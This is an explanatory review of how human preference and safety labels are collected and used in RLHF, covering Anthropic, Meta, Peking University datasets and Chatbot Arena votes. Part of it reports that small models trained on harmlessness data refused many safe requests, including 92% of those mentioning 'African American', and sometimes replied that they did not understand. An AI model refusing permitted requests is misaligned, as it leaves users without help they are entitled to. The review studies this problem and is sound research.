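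The researchers didn't use agreement to select labelers. When labelers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so selecting for agreement could have removed people who were good at finding hard cases.

Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attacker's success from 0 to 4, as the attacker had done. The researchers report Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect):

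| Who rated the attack | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

Agreement rose when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, so part of the disagreement was evidently about degree. But people also disagreed about whether an attack had worked. They rated whole conversations, so their ratings don't show how often two people would pick the same answer as more harmful. Two people could disagree about whether either answer is harmful but agree about which is worse, as with the strict and lenient labelers described earlier.

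Ganguli and colleagues note that judging how dangerous some technical answers are requires expertise in weapons or chemistry, and they didn't know whether their labelers had it. A labeler without it who is forced to choose between two such answers could pick the one that merely sounds less dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues suggest letting labelers report when an attack requires such expertise to assess, which would work much like a "can't tell" label.

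### An audit of the preferred answers

Two years later, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined what labelers had counted as harmful. Without clear guidelines, labelers had interpreted the task in very different ways. Most tried to get the model to produce something racist, violent or illegal, but some asked harmless questions, such as what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. All these comparisons have equal weight in the data set.

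The auditors then read a random 10% of the 42,000 preferred "harmless" conversations and sorted them into three categories:

| Category | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Gave a nonsensical answer, repeated the question or failed to understand it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Complied with the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions |
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons or explained the problem |

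The auditors call the harmful cases an "illusion of choice" because labelers could choose only between a harmful answer and a worse one. This assumes that the labelers chose correctly, since they could have rejected a safe answer by mistake. The categories also depend on the auditors' judgment. When they classified 400 conversations a second time, agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50), although the share of conversations in each category barely changed.

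An automated check gave very different results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used an OpenAI model to classify the answers in 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs as safe or unsafe. The model rated 6.6% of the preferred answers and 12.8% of the rejected ones unsafe. In 8% of pairs, only the rejected answer was unsafe, which implies that both answers were unsafe in about 5% of pairs. The sample may include helpfulness conversations, and the model may have used a narrower definition of harm than the auditors did, so the share of pairs with two harmful answers is quite uncertain.

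Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small, older language models on the data. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers and then applied DPO. The imitation step ignores the rejected answers, so it treats a "less harmful" answer as a good example to copy. The researchers tested the models on 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. These are the shares that each model refused:

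| Model | Training data | Safe requests | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Both parts | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Both parts | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Both parts | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data changed the models' behavior, even though many of the preferred answers were bad. In a separate test with toxic text, the chance that GPT-2 would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16% when this data was added. The reductions for the other two models were smaller. Labels on pairs of bad answers can evidently still help make a model less harmful.

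But some of the answers counted as refusals were failures to understand the question. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry," which also appears in "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question." Pythia gave that reply when asked how to terminate a contract. They think the models probably learned to reply this way from the many unhelpful answers that labelers had preferred to harmful ones.

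The models may also have learned to refuse because of the topics in the red-teaming prompts. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests containing "African American" but only 20% of those containing "older," which was more common in the helpfulness data. Removing all conversations whose prompts mentioned such groups reduced GPT-2's refusals of safe requests from 33.7% to 23.2%, but Pythia's rose slightly. The researchers didn't train a model on only the conversations they had judged acceptable, so their experiments can't show how much of the unnecessary refusal came from the poor quality of the preferred answers.

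## Safety data in which both answers are unsafe: Llama 2 and PKU-SafeRLHF

Anthropic's labelers recorded which of two answers was more harmful, but not whether either was safe. Meta and researchers at Peking University have since had labelers record whether each answer was safe. Meta also asked its labelers how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. The Peking University researchers used their safety labels to train a model that scores answers on a scale where zero separates safe from unsafe.

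### Meta's four-step scale

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its Llama 2 chatbots using more than 1.4 million comparisons that it collected itself. Labelers wrote a prompt and compared two answers from different versions of the model. They had to pick one and say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure." The last option doesn't separate near-ties from pairs that the labeler couldn't compare.

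Meta collected safety comparisons separately from helpfulness comparisons. For the safety data, labelers wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers and chose the safer answer according to written guidelines. The safety labels divide these pairs into three groups:

| Safety of the two answers | Share of safety data |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer safe, other answer unsafe | 18% |
| Both safe | 47% |
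| Both unsafe | 35% |

Pairs with two unsafe answers were almost twice as common as pairs with only one. Meta left out pairs in which the labeler had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer.

The unsafe answers were concentrated on certain prompts. The shares imply that 44% of answers were unsafe. If the two answers to a prompt had been unsafe independently, only about 19% of pairs would have had two unsafe answers and 49% would have had one. The pairs Meta left out could explain this difference only if it had discarded more than 60 pairs for every 100 it kept. A developer who drops all pairs with two unsafe answers will therefore lose many of the prompts on which the model fails most often.

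Meta then tested how often its reward models predicted the labelers' choices on new pairs. The table gives the safety model's accuracy on safety comparisons and the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons:

| How much better the labeler found the chosen answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
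| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

On the weakest preferences, both reward models were only slightly more accurate than chance. Touvron and colleagues point to labelers' subjectivity and the fine details that separate similar answers, and report that labelers also agreed less on such pairs. Low accuracy on these pairs doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model is bad, since no model can predict a labeler's guess.

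Weak preferences were also common. If every test pair counts equally, an average of 64.5% implies that at least 56% of the safety pairs were in the two weakest groups and at most 24% were in the strongest.

Meta found that mixing 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training especially improved its accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. This suggests that labelers who had to pick the safer of two safe answers may have chosen partly by helpfulness.

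### Adding strength to the loss

Anthropic had used the strength of a preference only to discard the weakest comparisons. Meta built it into the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The margin m is larger when the labeler reported a stronger preference.

If m is 1, two equal scores give a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.69, and the chosen answer has to score one point higher than the other to bring the loss down to 0.69. If 75% of labelers prefer A, and all of them report a preference strength that is assigned this margin, the best-fitting gap in scores grows from 1.10 to 1.78. A single label can therefore indicate that a gap is large, which otherwise takes many labels on the same pair.

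According to Touvron and colleagues, the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. But the loss still depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the margin doesn't restore information about how good or bad the answers are in absolute terms. Two unsafe answers get the same margin as two safe ones if the labeler's preference was equally strong.

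### Labeling safety before ranking

*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a data set from Peking University in which labelers judged harmlessness and helpfulness separately. The researchers took questions mostly from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and had a small chatbot answer each one several times. Labelers first checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and incitement to violence. They could label an answer safe only if it posed no risk of any kind when read together with the question. In a second stage, labelers saw these safety labels and ranked the answers to each question once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every unsafe answer had to come below every safe one.

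At first, labelers did everything in one step. They disagreed with the researchers so much about what counted as harmless that a large part of the rankings was unusable. Splitting the task raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

When two answers were almost equally safe, labelers were also instructed to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. A bare refusal was safe, but an answer that added advice, facts or moral guidance was safer. If the choice was still hard, labelers had to use their best judgment. They could add a note or mark the ranking as very uncertain only if the two answers were completely equal, which the instructions said should be very rare. Most of these tie-breakers describe good answers, so they probably help less when both answers are unsafe.

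Labelers agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on the harmlessness rankings. About 55% of the safety labels were "unsafe," so random labels in the same proportions would agree about 51% of the time. Random rankings of two answers would agree 50% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, labelers therefore scored roughly 0.63 for safety and 0.22 for the rankings. The rankings also include pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, whose order follows from the safety labels, so agreement about which of two unsafe answers is worse may be lower still.

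*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) added three severity levels for unsafe answers. People can deal with minor harm on their own. Moderate harm requires help from the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. Because two answers at the same level can still differ, labelers had to say which was safer unless their content was highly similar.

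In one example from the instructions, a user who is disappointed with society asks how to protest against the government. Answer A proposes a secret organization that would eventually overthrow the government by force. Answer B proposes fake accounts, misleading posts and a demonstration. Both are unsafe, but A is severe and B moderate, so B is safer. The answers in another pair from the data are much closer. Both explain how to steal classified information, both are severe, and both recommend much the same deceptive emails. The data set still lists one as safer, but a second labeler could easily have chosen the other.

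Labelers could withdraw a pair if the answers were almost identical, if the choice was purely a matter of taste, or if it required expert knowledge they lacked. Withdrawn pairs therefore include both ties and pairs the labelers couldn't judge. The remaining labels are partly shaped by GPT-4, because labelers took into account the harm category and severity level it suggested for each answer, along with its reasons.

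### A cost model with a zero point

*Safe RLHF* (2023), also from Peking University, describes how to train a model on both kinds of label. The researchers call it a cost model because a higher score means a more harmful answer. If w is the more harmful of two answers and l the less harmful, the loss is

loss = −log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w · C_w) − log σ(s_l · C_l).

C is an answer's cost, and s is +1 if labelers called the answer unsafe and −1 if they called it safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which ranks the two answers. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below zero.

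Consider again the two ways to embarrass a colleague: a sarcastic compliment (answer A) and the same compliment sent to the whole office (answer B). Suppose labelers call both answers unsafe, since bullying is one of the listed harms, and rank B as more harmful. These are the losses for three sets of scores, all with B one point above A:

| Cost of B | Cost of A | Ranking term | Safety terms | Total loss |
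|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 1.45 | 1.76 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.31 | 3.44 | 3.75 |

The ranking term is the same in every row, so only the safety terms change the loss. They make it lowest in the first row, where both answers are above zero. If labelers had called both answers safe, the last row would have had the lowest loss, 0.75, and the first row the highest.

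The ranking term lowers A's cost because B is worse, while the term for A's unsafe label raises it. These two effects are equal when B's cost is 2 and A's is 1. If training raises B's cost further, A's settles at about half of B's. A, the less harmful answer, therefore gets a lower cost than B but still counts as unsafe.

Safety labels are also useful when labelers split evenly over whether A or B is worse. The best-fitting cost for both answers is 2.2 if 90% of labelers call each one unsafe, and −2.2 if 90% call each one safe. In either case, an ordinary reward model would learn only that the two scores should be equal.

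*Safe RLHF* explains the zero point by imagining an answer on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Each safety label then works like a comparison with this imagined answer. Since the zero is the same for every prompt, the labels also put answers to different prompts on a common scale.

When trained on data from all three rounds of the project, the cost model correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe, but correctly ranked only 70% of pairs. Labelers also agreed with each other more often on whether answers were safe than on how to rank them. In the later project, Ji and colleagues compared the cost model's scores with safety grades given by people. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, which is also where the grading scale separated unsafe answers from safe ones.

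### Using the zero point in training

The language model is then trained to maximize helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Each answer's overall score is its helpfulness minus λ times its cost. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, so that harm counts for more, and falls when it is below. A cost model trained only on rankings wouldn't work here, because its zero would be arbitrary.

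Within a single prompt, only the differences between the answers' costs directly affect training, as with ordinary rewards. High costs matter only because they raise the average and therefore λ. The average can also meet the limit even when one answer is bad. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which is below a limit of zero.

Over three rounds of this training, the share of answers that labelers considered harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The researchers also tried seven fixed values in place of the adjustable λ, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well when GPT-4 judged the answers. These results support combining rankings with safety labels, but they don't isolate the effect of comparing two unsafe answers.

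### A study that dropped these pairs

In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a program to draw harmful answers out of chatbots over several turns. They scored the safety of those answers with a reward model trained partly on an earlier version of PKU-SafeRLHF that contained over 300,000 comparisons.

In preliminary experiments, the reward model did worse on the researchers' own test set when its training data included pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe. The researchers read these pairs, found that the two answers were often hard to tell apart in safety, and concluded that the labels might be adding noise. They kept only the 51,166 pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, about a sixth of the total.

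This is direct evidence against using such pairs, but it is limited. Zhang and colleagues don't report how large the drop was, or whether pairs of unsafe answers would have caused it without the pairs of safe ones. Their loss also contained only the ranking term, so a pair of unsafe answers gave their model no information about the level, and no information at all if the labelers had guessed. In a cost model, the same pair would at least show that both answers are unsafe. And if the test set mostly measured whether the model could tell safe answers from unsafe ones, getting better at judging degrees of harm could hardly have improved its score.

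The final training data did not exclude comparisons between harmful answers either. It included 42,393 comparisons from Anthropic's data set. An audit of a sample of that data set's preferred answers found that about 44% were harmful. At that rate, and if the labelers never preferred a harmful answer to a harmless one, about 18,500 of these pairs had two harmful answers.

The researchers used the finished model partly to find the chatbot's worst answer. At each turn, their program tried several messages and kept the one whose answer got the lowest safety score. If several answers are harmful, the model has to judge which is most harmful, and it doesn't learn that directly from pairs of one safe and one harmful answer.

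### Evidence for teaching degrees of harm

The best evidence for keeping comparisons between answers with the same safety label comes from an experiment on BeaverTails. Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each kind of harm, and used either the average or the highest of their probabilities as the cost. GPT-4 then compared the harmlessness of the trained chatbots' answers with that of the original chatbot's. The chatbot trained with rankings won 82.6% of its comparisons, while the chatbots trained with classifiers won 64.5% using the highest probability and 59.1% using the average.

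The ranking of a mixed pair adds nothing to its safety labels, because the rules always put the safe answer first. Any new information in the rankings must come from pairs in which both answers are safe or both are unsafe, and the experiment can't show which kind of pair mattered more. Combining 14 classifiers may also have been a poor way to use the labels, so some of the advantage may not come from the rankings.

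A classifier also outputs the probability that an answer is unsafe, not how harmful it is. That probability may be close to 100% both for an insult and for a plan to poison a city's water, so training against it does little to make the chatbot prefer the insult. That preference matters early in training, as it does with robots that can't walk yet, and later whenever the chatbot's safeguards fail.

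But degrees of harm are hard to learn. Ji and colleagues trained a model to judge the severity of single answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. It distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones 93% of the time, but identified only 47% of the answers with minor harm, compared with 85% for moderate harm and 64% for severe harm. Comparisons between answers at clearly different levels of severity may therefore be more useful than comparisons between answers at the same level. Developers could keep the pairs of unsafe answers that clearly differ in severity and drop the rest.

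### Current methods

Recent projects use these labels differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the Peking University method to multimodal models, which process other kinds of data as well as text. The weight on harm still depends on a moving average of the cost model's scores, so the zero point matters as much as before.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains its cost model only on safety labels, without comparisons. The researchers object that ranking two safe answers forces one of them to have a higher cost, which could push that cost above zero. They add that five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings would outweigh the labels.

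This second point doesn't fit the loss given in *Safe RLHF*, which has two safety terms for each comparison. The ten comparisons therefore give twenty safety terms, and each answer's label counts four times. If the scores could vary freely, these terms would keep even the worst-ranked safe answer below zero. A real network can still make mistakes because it has to score many prompts at once. The objection would be stronger if each label counted only once.

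The older cost model made many such mistakes in their tests. They used both cost models to score 1,000 answers from a chatbot trained with the older method. The new model classified 786 answers as safe, and human experts agreed on 714. The older model classified only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86, so it identified at most 12% of the safe answers. For example, it gave a high cost to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the answer mentioned picking locks.

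This result suggests that a zero point learned on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. It doesn't show that rankings caused the errors, because the researchers deliberately included harmless answers with alarming words in the new model's training data, and that alone could explain the improvement. They also called any answer unsafe if it contained information that someone could misuse, whatever the user's intent. That rule is simple to apply but ignores degrees of harm.

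NVIDIA took a third approach for Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model from December 2025. For harmful prompts, it built pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, so it is clear which answer is better. This also gives the reward model a safe answer to prompts that a chatbot would usually answer unsafely both times, and Meta's data suggest there are many such prompts. But these pairs contain no information about which of two unsafe answers is worse.

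The reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano rates each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks the two on a six-point scale with no middle option. If the ratings are equal, the ranking breaks the tie. Two answers both rated 1 might score 1.5 and 0.5, and two both rated 5 might score 5.5 and 4.5. These ratings measure helpfulness rather than safety, but they preserve the answers' absolute level, as the cost model's zero does.

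Pairs of unsafe answers also become rarer as chatbots improve. If 53% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, as at the start of the Peking University project, and the two answers to a prompt are independent, 28% of pairs will contain two harmful answers. If only 2.5% of answers are harmful, about 0.06% of pairs will. The real share would be higher because harmful answers cluster on certain prompts, but developers would still have to search for such pairs. The Peking University researchers began searching in their second round, when they wrote new attacks because the chatbot already handled most of the old prompts safely.

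## The “both are bad” votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and then picks one, declares a tie or says, for any reason, that both are bad. The site names the models after the vote. The research organization LMSYS originally ran the site, and a separate company now runs it under the name Arena. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, describes the same blind procedure, and Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes made after the names appear don't count toward the rankings.

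Voters set their own standards. The company, then called LMArena, told them that sometimes both responses "aren't up to your standards" and that they didn't have to vote if they were unsure which was better. None of the four buttons means "can't tell," so a voter who can't compare the answers must either leave without voting or press a button that means something else.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined Chatbot Arena's public log from May 2023, just after the "both are bad" button appeared, to August 2024. Of the 1.8 million votes, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third picked no winner.

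### How the ratings count a rejected pair

The early ratings treated the two kinds of vote identically. The site used the Elo system from chess, which updates a model's rating after each vote:

new rating = old rating + K(y − E)

Here y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, E is the score the current ratings predict, and K is the step size. *Human level representation?*, an online discussion of the rankings, quotes the rating code, which set y to 0.5 for both "tie" and "both are bad."

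Suppose one model has a rating 200 points above the other's, so E is 0.76 for the stronger model and 0.24 for the weaker. If K is 4, a "both are bad" vote lowers the stronger model's rating by about one point and raises the weaker model's by the same amount, even though the voter judged both answers bad.

A participant in the discussion suggested counting the vote as a loss for both models against an imaginary perfect AI. This would add information about absolute quality to the ratings, much as the safety labels in *Safe RLHF* did by acting as comparisons with an imagined borderline answer. But the perfect AI's rating would rise whenever voters became stricter.

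Today the site uses the Bradley–Terry model. Neither the FAQ nor the post in which LMArena announced its current ranking code explains how "both are bad" votes count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which records changes since July 2025, doesn't mention any change in how they count, so they probably still count as half a win for each model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of votes from 2025, instead scores a tie as 0.5 and a "both bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss.

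The choice affects how far apart two models appear. Suppose that of 100 votes comparing models A and B, A wins 43, B wins 21, 19 are ties and 17 are "both are bad", which is close to the average split in the log.

| Votes without a winner | A's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties and "both are bad" votes | 67% | 124 points |
| Count ties as half a win, drop "both are bad" votes | 63% | 94 points |
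| Count both as half a win | 61% | 78 points |

Some newer comparisons record no "both are bad" votes. In March 2026, the site began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and it has counted these votes toward the rankings since May. Arena drops the comparison if the user skips it, so every vote picks A or B, and a user who skips because both answers are terrible has no effect on the ratings. Users also favored the answer on the left in these comparisons, which the company now corrects for.

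### A threshold for acceptance

Chen and colleagues describe a voter's decision with a simple rule. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both if

max(q_A, q_B) < r.

If at least one answer reaches the threshold, the voter compares them. Rejection depends only on the better answer, so a voter who finds one answer acceptable and the other dreadful will pick the acceptable one. Lee and colleagues gave the simulated labeler in their robot experiments the same kind of rule, with a threshold that rose as the robot improved.

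Here is how two voters with different thresholds would judge three pairs with the same gap:

| Quality of A | Quality of B | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Both are bad | Both are bad |
| 4 | 6 | B is better | Both are bad |
| 6 | 8 | B is better | B is better |

In every row, both voters think B is better by the same amount. Their votes differ only because of the pair's level and their own standards. Both would also vote "both are bad" on a pair with qualities of 0 and 4, even though its gap is twice as large.

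The log fits this rule in one respect. Voters rejected both answers in 20.4% of comparisons in the weakest third of model pairs and 14.5% in the strongest third. "Both are bad" votes therefore partly reflect the absolute quality of the answers, but the difference is modest given how much the models varied.

### Unchanged models, harsher votes

If the threshold rises, voters will reject more pairs of answers even when the models stay the same. To test for this, Chen and colleagues kept only the votes on models whose versions were fixed, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. Some were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, which the vendor promises not to alter. Others were models whose weights are public in a single release. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro" because a company can replace the model behind such a name.

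They then fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each pair of models and a common monthly trend. The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so the trend reflects only changes in the votes on the same pair. A pair of weak models that joined the site late therefore can't create a trend.

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, when the share rose by 1.91 points a month. Most pairs were on the site for only part of the period, so the trend combines many short, overlapping histories.

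Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. The fourteen increases aren't independent, since the pairs share models, voters and months, but they show the trend without a regression.

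Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the later month would score about 78% against a typical model from the earlier one. Someone who measured quality by the raw share of these votes would wrongly conclude that chatbots hadn't improved.

### Which answer voters preferred

Almost all of the additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, which pick one of the answers. The share of decisive votes fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed about the same. If voters had just become less able to tell the answers apart, their remaining decisive votes would have moved toward an even split.

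In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, with no measurable trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). Over that year's 7.4 months of data, its share changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction (95% confidence interval), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In the first months of the log, when there were few votes, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level and recovered only partly. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore comes mainly from 2024.

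The stronger model's flat share also suggests that voters weren't just guessing when they chose between poor answers. Suppose decisive votes fall from 70 in 100 to 56 because voters now reject 14 pairs that they would once have judged. If those 14 choices had been coin flips, the stronger model would have won seven of them, and dropping them would raise its share of the rest from 66.5% to about 71%, well outside the confidence interval. This evidence is indirect, because a decline in voters' care at the same time could have hidden the rise. The 14 pairs would also be just below the new threshold, and choices between worse answers might be less reliable.

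Counting "both are bad" votes as ties would make the two models look closer even though neither had changed. In the earlier example, A led B by 78 points when ties and "both are bad" votes each counted as half a win. If 14 of the 64 decisive votes became "both are bad" votes, in proportion to each model's wins, the lead would shrink to 60 points, although voters who picked a winner would still favor A by two to one.

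Pooling "both are bad" votes with ties has little effect on the overall ranking. Chen and colleagues counted both kinds of vote as half a win in their own ratings, which correlated at 0.999 with ratings from decisive votes alone. Pooling mostly shrinks the gaps between models rather than changing their order.

### Harder prompts, a new interface or stricter voters

A fixed pair of models can still face harder prompts. The log contains no text, but it records the language of each prompt, whether it involves code or math, and seven tags for features such as complexity. LMSYS had a language model assign all the tags afterward by the same criteria, so their meaning didn't change over time. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with these and other controls:

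| Votes or controls | Rise per month (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Controls for prompt content | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts, single exchange | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Frequently repeated prompts | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major page changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
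| Within periods between any page changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |

The trend was also positive in each of the seven most common languages. But the controls are crude and explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, even with the number of exchanges and the length of the prompt added. If unrecorded features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, all features together would need to explain 23% of the variation to reduce the trend to zero. If they explained 10%, the rise would still be about one point a month.

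Frequently repeated prompts come closest to a fixed set of questions, but the estimate for them is too imprecise to show how much of the rise is due to harder questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.5 points, and the mix of repeated prompts could also have changed. Harder questions may therefore explain part of the rise, though probably not all of it.

Another possibility is that the models' answers changed even though the versions didn't. A company can alter a fixed model's hidden instructions or length limit. Llama 3 70B's answers grew about 6% longer each month after allowing for prompt length and language. Of 40 models checked, only eight had stable answer lengths. The rise in “both are bad” votes was smaller among pairs of these eight, but still clear.

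The site's software also changed during the period, with 56 edits to the voting page, 11 of them major. The estimates in the last two rows of the table are far apart, so they support the direction of the trend more than its size. Voters were unusually harsh in the last week of the log. On August 7, 2024, traffic surged and the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs jumped by almost nine points. Leaving out that week lowers the overall trend to 1.56 points a month.

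The researchers also followed individual voters, using an identifier that LMSYS derived from the network address. Among 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of models rose by 1.90 points a month. In the strictest test, which used only cases where the same identifier had judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68. Turnover among voters can't explain these results unless several people often shared an address. But the prompts differed between votes, so the tests don't show the same person rejecting an answer they had once accepted.

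New voters also became harsher. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad." These voters hadn't learned their standards from the site, unless they had voted earlier from another address. They may have used better chatbots elsewhere, or the later arrivals may have been different kinds of people.

If good answers do raise people's standards, the effect is probably gradual. The site chooses the models at random, so Chen and colleagues could check whether people voted more harshly just after seeing a strong model, and they found that people did not. Voters may have slowly become used to better AI, but the average quality of models on the site rose at a nearly constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily during those months would fit the data equally well.

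Chen and colleagues use "pickier" both for voters who demand more from an answer and for voters who notice more of its faults. In the rule above, demanding more raises r and noticing more faults lowers q, but either change produces the same vote. Averaging over more voters would not remove this drift, unlike the inconsistency of paid labelers, whose ratings moved up and down on repeated items.

### Correcting for the drift

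Votes on unchanged models can help estimate how much of a shift in a model's "both are bad" rate comes from the model itself. Suppose voters reject both answers in 12% of a model's comparisons in January and 20% in June, a rise of eight points. If the rate for pairs of other models that did not change rose by seven points over the same months, only one point of the rise is left to attribute to the model.

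Chen and colleagues measured the share of "both are bad" votes for 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. The share rose significantly for 17 of them in pairs that included the model, so a company tracking it would have concluded that those models had deteriorated. For each model, they then estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that drift from the model's trend. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

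The correction removes anything that affects all the models, including harder prompts or a change to the page. Its success therefore shows that the models shared the drift, but not that voters caused it. Fixed pairs of prompts and answers would provide a stricter check, because the prompts would stay the same too.

A site also has to keep its reference models in use. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, or when several companies offer cheaper and better ones. This suits visitors who want good answers, but it leaves fewer models with long voting histories.

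Whether to apply the correction depends on the purpose. A company should remove the drift if it wants to know whether its model has deteriorated, but keep it if it wants to know whether its customers are satisfied, since an answer that people accepted in 2023 may no longer be good enough. Developers who train on these votes face the same choice, because pooling "both are bad" labels from different years combines different standards. Labels that pick a winner appear less affected, at least within 2024.

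The log ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether standards have kept rising. LMArena (2025) released another 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. These include the text but cover only 14 weeks, and the site introduced a new interface partway through. Arena's voters are people who enjoy comparing chatbots, so the general public may not have become stricter at the same rate.

### What draws reveal about the question

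Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, asked whether a vote without a winner means that two models are equally able. They used 106,000 votes on text answers, 24,000 on AI search tools and 30,000 on models that interpret images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the votes were draws.

They went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. They predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning were close enough. They did this with each of four rating systems, once updating the ratings after every vote and once leaving them unchanged after draws. In both cases, they predicted the outcome of every vote, including draws.

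Ignoring draws improved accuracy by an average of 3.0% in relative terms for Elo, 1.1% for the Bradley–Terry model, and 0.7% and 0.5% for the other two systems. With Elo on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Omitting the same number of votes at random produced no gain, so using less data doesn't explain the improvement. Draws evidently made the ratings slightly worse by moving the ratings of unequal models closer together.

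To find out when draws occur, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If someone asks for the capital of France, two models of very different ability will probably give the same answer. The difference between the two models' ratings hardly affected how often they drew. Even among the tenth of votes with the largest differences, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely than usual.

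*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) appears to contradict this. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, closely matched models tied more often. The tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the estimated margin, and the median tie rate was 21.1% for the closest pairs. But a correlation can be strong even when the effect is small, and averaging hundreds of votes per pair makes this more likely by removing most of the variation between questions. If the tie rate fell steadily from 21% to 18% as the gap between models widened, the correlation across pairs would be strong, but knowing the gap would barely help predict whether a single vote would be a tie.

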